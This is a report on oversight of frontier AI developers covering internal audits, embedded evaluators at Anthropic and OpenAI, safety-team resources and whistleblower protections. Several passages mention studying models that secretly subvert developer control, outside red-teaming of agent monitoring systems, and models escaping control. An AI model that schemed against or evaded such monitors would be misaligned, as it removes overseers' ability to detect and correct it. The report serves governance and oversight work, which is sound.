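| System | Medium, because ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of it | Medium, because it touches important infrastructure but seldom the release itself | At a medium pace, since logging and access rules change more slowly than models |
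| Governance | Low, because it relies on interviews and documents | Low, mainly extra procedures and reports | Slowly, since companies seldom change who decides |
| All three together | Highest in total, with some savings from shared evidence | Medium, if the company spreads out the work | Slowly, since one level can reveal a failure at another |

Audits that only review documents are the cheapest kind, and they can also be the most misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it had failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then used. An auditor who read only the documents might have given Equifax a good report.

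Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of how dangerous a model is, but they can't show whether someone could steal the weights. System-level audits can show whether the company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

Gomez and colleagues note that many developers already bring in outsiders to test their models, which makes further model-level audits cheaper. That could also be a reason for a new internal audit team to start with systems instead, where auditors can use established methods from cybersecurity and are less likely to repeat others' work.

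### Who audits, how often, and with what access

A company can staff its internal audit team with its own employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the company well and work within its security systems. But outsiders may doubt their independence, and an engineer who joins the audit team could end up auditing a control they designed. An outside firm has experience and looks more independent, but it may want to sell the company consulting or software, and giving it sensitive data increases the risk of a leak.

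Gomez and colleagues prefer the combination, in which an internal chief audit executive sets the plan and brings in specialists for particular audits. The executive can keep the most sensitive material away from these specialists. A company can also change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely internal one between 2018 and 2024.

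Across industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year, which is slow for frontier AI. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that a major model comes out about every 110 days and that the computing power used for training doubles about every six months. At that pace, developers would release about three major models between annual audits, and the computing power used for training would roughly quadruple.

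More frequent audits take staff away from other work, including safety work. Gomez and colleagues would therefore review governance and stable systems once a year, and hold reviews every three or six months for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. An unscheduled review could follow an unexpected event, such as a release that went ahead without a required signature. But even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so it can't settle a dispute about a launch nine days away.

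Software can also check some controls continuously, for instance by comparing each access to the weights with a list of approved staff. Someone then has to check the software, and Gomez and colleagues mention the worry that this leads to an infinite regress. In practice the regress can stop early, because someone can test the software by deliberately breaking the rule once a month and checking whether it detects the violation.

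Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to whatever they need, which is awkward when a leak could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four types:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, policies and board minutes. These show what the company intends to do, and sharing them with auditors carries little risk.
- **Procedural:** system documents and test methods. These show whether a control is well designed, but could help an attacker get around it.
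- **Operational:** interviews, incident records and walkthroughs. These show what people really do, including the rules they skip under pressure.
- **Technical:** logs, code, test results and the weights themselves. Full access to these carries the most risk.

If auditors see too little, they can offer only limited assurance, the profession's term for a weaker conclusion. Audits of Boeing's 737 MAX production show why operational information matters. Auditors had to look at the work itself to discover that staff were systematically failing to follow Boeing's written procedures. Companies can reduce the risk that such access leads to leaks by limiting how long it lasts or by having auditors work in a sealed environment.

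### An audit of access to unreleased weights

A hypothetical AI developer keeps the weights of its next model in a secure store. To open the store, an employee needs a current work-related reason and a security manager's approval, which expires after 90 days. Software logs every access and sends an alert if anyone copies a large amount of data. The board has put this control on the year's audit plan.

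Two internal auditors and a hired security specialist begin by reading the rule. They notice that it covers employees but not AI agents, which also have accounts. This is a design flaw, so it would exist even if everyone obeyed the rule.

They then compare the accounts that can open the store with the register of approvals. Of the 140 accounts, 118 have current approval. Fifteen of the other 22 belong to people who moved to other teams and kept their access. Automated systems, including agents that run tests overnight, use the remaining seven. The logs for those seven record the account name but not who started the job.

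The auditors also pick 25 of the year's 600 approvals at random, and each has a reason and a signature. This doesn't rule out a widespread problem, because if one approval in ten were defective, a random sample of 25 would still contain no defective ones about 7% of the time.

On a Saturday, the specialist copies a dummy file the same size as the weights. The alert goes out within four minutes to an inbox that nobody reads until Monday. The software works as designed, but a thief would have had almost two days to get away.

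The audit team didn't need to see the weights to learn this, only the list of accounts, the approvals, the logs and the dummy file. A company therefore has little reason to refuse an audit of this control on the grounds that its weights are too sensitive.

The report rates the unread alerts and the agents' accounts as serious problems. Managers close the 15 old accounts that day and promise weekend cover within two weeks and better logs for the agents within 60 days. Three months later, the specialist copies the dummy file again on a public holiday, and a security officer phones within ten minutes. The new logs are late because the engineers were busy with a launch. The chief audit executive tells the board's audit committee, which can now order managers to suspend the agents' access until the logs are ready.

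### Why outside assessors moved into the offices

Until recently, outside assessors usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that much depends on things that testing a model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every agent. Apollo Research now works as an embedded assessor, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but the 2026 incidents support the argument.

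Two short exercises also show what outsiders can find when they have access to a developer's internal systems. METR's *Updates* page describes how a staff member at the nonprofit spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found a number of new vulnerabilities. Both exercises were effectively system-level audits, though they weren't called that. Since one or two people could find new weaknesses in three weeks, there are probably more to be found.

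### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access. The team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They also have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

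METR publishes its own conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. These other evaluators get less access than METR and have narrower rights to publish.

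Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's first major report from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

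The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a report about the danger of moving too fast, but it applies to almost any evidence of how quickly AI research is accelerating. METR did have the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

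*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report that METR reviewed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, from which METR calculated the factor of 1.97, Anthropic thought a figure above two was plausible. The public sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to the threshold. The public learned this because someone outside the company had read both versions.

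### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of what most of the four will do.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it gets |
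|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and talks with researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, to help find and fix problems | A chance to analyse model internals with its own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records |
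| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |

Goodfire's role is unusual because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but a company that helps fix a training run isn't in a good position to judge it afterwards. METR has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring again.

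Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good claims to audit because evidence could disprove each one.

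The restrictions on interviews are more troubling. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that Apollo Research can't publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

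Formal confirmation protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But an engineer might tell an assessor that a team switched off a monitor for a week in July. If the logs are missing because the monitor was off, the assessor may have no other evidence, and OpenAI can decide whether the public hears about it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week assessment starting in early December. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models.

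This ban keeps the public from learning about the models that may be most worrying, since staff may use them for months before anyone outside knows they exist. The full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, so they could have more effect than the public report if the committee reads them and someone there is willing to act.

A six-week pilot is a reasonable way to begin, but it isn't what Altman promised, and critics quickly pointed out the gap. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

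### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can also review a company's argument that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires such a review of its risk reports only once the company has a model past the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, so outside review of its later reports should now be required.

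METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025, when it published its review of a pilot report on sabotage. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's written answers, interviews and a checklist of assumptions for that review, and did not directly inspect most of the underlying evidence. It identified where the evidence was strong or weak. This is closer to peer review than to an audit, because a reviewer can find flaws in an argument without knowing whether its facts are true.

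METR (2026) reviewed the section on risks from automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. After Anthropic prepared changes, METR updated its review to account for them, then published both versions and explained the differences. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material METR used, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

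This is the clearest public example of an outside assessor getting a frontier developer to revise a safety argument. However, the reviews came out in May, about three months after the report, and METR's two reviews of the August report came out in October and November. These reviews could improve the next report but came too late to influence decisions Anthropic had already based on the earlier one. To affect a release, an outside review has to start from a draft, as Anthropic's internal review does.

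### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

An assessor can be honest and still depend on the company it assesses. Three questions give a rough idea of how much.

| | Who pays | Who selects | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company | The board, which should appoint the chief audit executive | The company, which rarely does |
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no fee, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Anthropic invites METR | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
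| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI chooses Transluce and approves each staff member | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions and only about released models |

In financial auditing, the company pays the auditor, and rules try to limit the conflict of interest this creates. METR avoids the conflict by refusing payment, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms. METR raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months of 2026. But not every assessor can rely on donors, and an audit market that depended on them would be small.

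Refusing payment doesn't make METR fully independent either, because it needs access that only the companies can grant. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR's relations with these companies influenced its process and how hard it resisted redactions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this. An assessor that embarrasses one company also has to worry that others will deny it access.

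Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would require METR to step aside. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, though it is harder to write a rule about friendships.

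Gyges's strongest criticism is about METR's authority. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, and a supervisor can order changes. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR can only publish its findings or leave in protest. Leaving would attract attention, as the resignations from Axon's ethics board did, but it would also end METR's access.

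Two and a half people would also be too few to monitor a company that already had about 1,300 employees in 2025, though they could answer one well-chosen question in eleven weeks. Gyges published his essay in September, before METR's November report. Since then, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed a threshold, which suggests that METR's social ties don't prevent it from criticising Anthropic.

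### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means making a company look safer than it is. Internal audit is open to this because its reports are usually private. A company can announce that it has an audit function, assign it harmless topics to review, and never publish the results. A weak audit can then do harm, because directors who might have asked questions assume the auditors already have.

Outside assessors can lend a company credibility in the same way, sometimes without wanting to. Schuett treats METR as an auditor in his article, though he mentions in a footnote that METR does not regard itself as one. If a company advertises that METR works in its offices, many people will still assume that METR has checked everything important.

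To tell a real check from one done for show, it helps to know whether the assessors chose at least some of the topics, found something managers did not want to hear, and came back to see whether it was fixed. It also helps to know whether someone outside management received the complete report. The February review produced an unwelcome finding and a follow-up. It is too early to judge OpenAI's assessors, who started only recently.

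The word "audit" may also lead people to expect more than anyone can deliver. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that many researchers can debate what it means. The redactions in METR's November report illustrate her concern, because they keep other researchers from examining the evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

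Cotra's argument applies mainly to model-level audits. An auditor doesn't need new science to find 15 old accounts that can still access the model weights. Companies could therefore start proper audits of access, logging and incident response immediately, while describing their alignment assessments more accurately as research.

### Proposals for standards and a self-regulator

The companies that signed the White House accord pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but did not define independence. Assessors have begun to fill this gap. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on minimum operating conditions for evaluators, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI. This should make it easier to compare one assessor's access with another's, though readers would still need to know whether the tests were good.

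David Manheim and colleagues proposed an AI audit standards board in 2024. They argued that AI changes too quickly for fixed audit standards, and that a growing collection of inconsistent standards could do harm because companies would ignore them. A permanent board would keep revising audit methods. It could, for instance, decide how hard assessors must try to draw out a dangerous capability before they report that they didn't find it, which each assessor now negotiates with the company.

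Even with a standards board, a company could still choose the most lenient qualified auditor. A 2026 proposal would go further and create a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States and is funded by its members. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them or expel them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and must approve most of its rules.

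A body like this could collect fees from every frontier developer and assign the assessors itself. Companies would still pay for their assessments, but they couldn't choose their assessors or threaten to replace them. The body could also pay specialists closer to industry salaries than most government agencies can, and compare results across companies.

Copying FINRA would be difficult because there are few frontier developers. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can expel one without losing much income. An AI regulator might get most of its money from five or six companies, any of which could cripple it by leaving. Brokers can't leave FINRA so easily, because American law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it. An AI version would need a similar law, and a government agency with enough expertise to notice if the members were running their regulator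 for their own benefit.

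## Staff, resources and ways to raise concerns

Staff are often the first to know that someone rushed a test or that a filter has stopped working, because they see the company every day, while outside assessors see only part of it for a few weeks or months. Their knowledge helps only if the company has enough qualified people, gives them the means to investigate concerns, and lets them report bad news without harming their careers.

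### What a risk team needs

In the hypothetical launch described earlier, the chief risk officer's team could rerun a doubtful test because it had staff who knew the first attempt was too weak, its own computing power, and several days to spare. Without these resources, a chief risk officer with the same title could have suspected a problem but not rerun the test to check.

The team also needed someone with the authority to delay the launch, and a tester who would report 57% with its margin of error instead of calling it a pass. Whether testers do that depends on the company's culture, especially on how managers treated the last person who reported an unwelcome result.

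Safety work needs staff, chips and time, and plenty of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. A fully staffed company can still be unable to check its models properly if its researchers are waiting for chips or have only one night left before a launch.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024 both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained.

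*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never received anything close to that share, according to about six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the failed dismissal of Sam Altman, because Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue for chips. One said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Tech Brew cites a later report in *The New Yorker* that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

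The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. It also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could have fully kept its promise while devoting a shrinking share of its computing power to safety. If a company's computing power doubles every year, it has 16 times as much after four years, and a fifth of the original amount is then 1.25% of the total.

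Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike complained publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and promised to raise safety work to match the stakes of each new model, with more emphasis on testing models under development. There is a reasonable case for that change, but the change doesn't explain why the team was short of compute while it still existed.

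A more useful promise would set a number of chip-hours per quarter, or a share of the computing capacity the company has at the time. Research managers who compete for the same chips shouldn't be able to withhold the safety team's allocation, and internal auditors could check every quarter that the team had received it.

### Headcounts and departures

There is little public data on how many people work on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) roughly estimates that they might all fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. Anthropic alone had about 1,300 employees in 2025. Any estimate depends on who is counted as safety staff, since an engineer who builds misuse filters may work on a product team, and a researcher on an alignment team may spend much of the week making models more useful.

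Public figures for the share of computing power devoted to safety are even scarcer. *The New Yorker* reported one of the few, 1% to 2%, for a team that OpenAI disbanded in 2024. METR has already examined headcount and computing data inside Anthropic, so companies could supply better numbers. An assessor with that access could publish how many people work mainly on catastrophic risk and what share of the chips they use.

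Departures are easier to see. At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the months before Leike and Sutskever resigned. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had listed more, including John Schulman, a co-founder. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Later that year, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears of losing control of AI. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, that resignation was a major reason senators of both parties negotiated a safety bill.

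People also leave jobs for money, boredom or a better offer, so one departure proves little. Several departures from the same team within a few months are a stronger signal. Directors could ask to interview each safety researcher who leaves. A departure also reduces the company's capacity, because a new recruit may take months to learn which test results to distrust.

### Everyone has to be ready to stop

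Even a well-staffed company may struggle to stop. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a 2023 essay, argues that everyone with power in an AI company has to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. It includes senior engineers in this group because they can take what they know to a competitor.

Signs of danger may be subtle, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to abandon a major plan. Staff who think the danger is exaggerated will look for ways around the rules, especially if testing has wasted their time before.

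Managers must also decide what everyone else should do during a pause. They can tell staff to stop all work, which is demoralising. They can let people choose their own projects, but some will carry on making models more capable. Or they can plan new work for everyone, which takes time they need to understand the danger. Employees who fear redundancy have a reason to argue that the pause is unnecessary, and those who disagree with it can leave.

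The essay compares AI companies with organisations that rarely have serious accidents despite dangerous work, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers. Few industries have managed this. One American hospital group reported a large fall in serious safety events, but only after eight years of work on its management and culture, and according to the essay, the figures may not be reliable. A former worker at a biology laboratory said that staff there did as little safety work as they could and that managers argued for putting experiments in the lowest risk category. AI developers classify their own models, so they face the same temptation to choose a low risk category.

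The essay therefore recommends making this kind of organisational work one of a company's top three priorities, led by someone with the chief executive's clear backing. It acknowledges that this ranking is based on personal experience of trying to change cultures. The reasoning about pauses is more persuasive than the ranking, and OpenAI's crisis in 2023 showed how quickly staff can threaten to leave. However, Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks in 2026 without any publicly known mass departure. Short pauses may be manageable, but a year-long pause remains untested. A company could make a longer pause easier by guaranteeing jobs and pay in advance and deciding which engineers would move to security or testing.

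### The exit agreements of 2024

For years, employees leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn describes separation agreements that let the company take back vested equity (shares an employee had already earned) from anyone who criticised it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. People who refused to sign could also lose their equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused anyway and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the news site Vox reported the terms in May, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The threat could still work without enforcement. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity.

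In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee. The hotline, which OpenAI had introduced that April, gave staff another way to report problems to the company, but it did not help those who had already done so and wanted to warn others.

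OpenAI dropped the equity terms. In July, insiders objected that its non-disclosure agreements also appeared to require staff to seek permission before speaking to regulators. That October, OpenAI became the first AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises the question of how much of the policy was public relations, given the timing. Whether employees can rely on the policy matters more than why OpenAI published it.

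By November 2025, OpenAI was saying it used non-disparagement clauses only where both sides agreed not to criticise each other. It still had confidentiality clauses that could restrict public statements, though not reports to regulators. Google DeepMind said something similar about reports to regulators, and Anthropic said its agreements contained no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. A researcher at OpenAI can now leave and criticise the company without losing shares, but could still break a contract by showing a journalist an internal test result.

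### Following one concern through OpenAI's channel

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) is detailed enough to follow step by step. Suppose an engineer learns that a team removed the hardest tasks from a test of biological weapons skills, then reported that the model was below the threshold.

Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI can use its policy for raising concerns. The company encourages them to discuss safety concerns with colleagues first, which makes sense because there may be a good reason for what looks like a problem. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. OpenAI says it can't see the metadata of anonymous reports, and Compliance can ask questions through the line without learning who is answering. But if only a few people knew about the problem, their manager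 could probably guess who reported it.

The next steps depend on how Compliance classifies the report. An intentional breach of an AI safety policy is misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and provides an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. A careless breach, or a decision that was reckless but broke no rule, is an "AI Safety Concern". OpenAI says its review of these concerns is not a formal investigation. The review considers whether the right people made the decision with enough information.

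When an engineer at OpenAI raises a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and may send the issue to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. The policy sets no deadline, so the concern could still be under review when the model launches. OpenAI promises only to tell the engineer when the review is over, and the policy describes no way to appeal or to take the concern straight to the committee.

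OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and can dismiss people who retaliate. It may also check on the person who raised the concern 30 to 45 days after some kinds of investigation close. Employees can go to any government authority at any time without telling OpenAI. Going to the press is much riskier, because OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

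Outsiders have sometimes learned of problems only because a former employee spoke up. In a letter to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan write that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, but changed its account after a former OpenAI employee and journalists revealed the test.

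### How the companies' policies compare

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports insiders, had criticised OpenAI's earlier policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it judged that the new version significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations and was the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI still found it unclear how independent Compliance is from executives and whether an employee could enforce the promises in court.

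AIWI also warns staff to get legal advice before they report internally. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably tell their employer first, so that figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous. A better reason for caution is that the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report to their company but not to the securities regulator.

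Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but AIWI (2025) notes that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic said that a broader private policy also covers credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Google DeepMind answered the same survey by citing Google's public code of conduct and unpublished internal policies.

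| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | California's minimum for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's code of conduct | The law itself |
| Who can report | Staff, interns and contractors | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
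| Safety concerns that break no rule | Yes | Yes, under its private policy | Yes, by its own account | Only if they involve catastrophic risk |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updates | Within 30 days for misconduct, at the end for safety concerns | Not given in its survey answers | Within 30 days, with an outcome within 90 | Every month |

Google DeepMind gave the strongest answers on deadlines, saying that staff can take a report to a regulator if the company misses one. But outsiders can't check those answers because the policies are private. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covers only breaches of law and sets no deadlines. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public policy from DeepSeek or Z.ai, and could not retrieve a policy mentioned in Meta's code of conduct.

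Publishing a whistleblowing policy wouldn't help much if staff never read it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's rules. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections because the laws might expose trade secrets. One unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies.

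### What California's law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, best known for requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, also gives some employees enforceable rights. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing a covered employee who reports concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's frontier AI rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

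Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They may withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. The quarterly reports let directors learn of staff concerns without waiting for managers to pass them on. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't commit the company to monthly updates or quarterly reports, though OpenAI may provide both in practice.

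The law makes retaliation suits easier for employees to win. An employee who was dismissed, for example, has to show that their report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

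The main weakness is that the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow definition to late amendments. An earlier version, described in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, referred simply to employees. An engineer who maintains computing clusters might notice someone copying model weights but have no formal responsibility for risk. That engineer could still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but would have less protection when warning of a danger that broke no law. The definition also excludes contractors.

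The law gives employees a favourable burden of proof, so "illusion" is too strong a word for their rights. But it would probably not have helped the executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had objected to a risky product and raised child-safety concerns. These concerns are serious but fall far below the law's threshold for catastrophe. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

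From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports, with identifying details removed. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies have few problems or that staff are afraid to speak up.

### Federal and European protection

The United States has no general federal law that protects private-sector employees who warn about AI. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections for private employees usually cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. If someone at OpenAI had foreseen that a model would break out of its test environment and had warned a federal agency, it isn't clear that federal law would have protected that person.

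Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar wording as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. A draft Great American AI Act has its own version. None of these had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. Karl Koch, one of Sayidali's two co-authors, helps lead AIWI, so they have a stake in the campaign, but they are right in their main point that an employee shouldn't have to identify a broken statute before warning the government about a dangerous model.

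A federal law could also end the employee protections in California's bill, unless Congress kept or replaced them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. California's bill does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The European Union protects more people. OpenAI's appendix on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive lists former employees, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and people who help a whistleblower among those protected. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. It mainly covers reports of breaches of EU law, so a warning about a reckless but legal decision may not be protected. The AI Act narrows that gap by making some safety practices mandatory.

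### When AI does more of the work

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If development doubles in speed and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have half as much time to examine each change.

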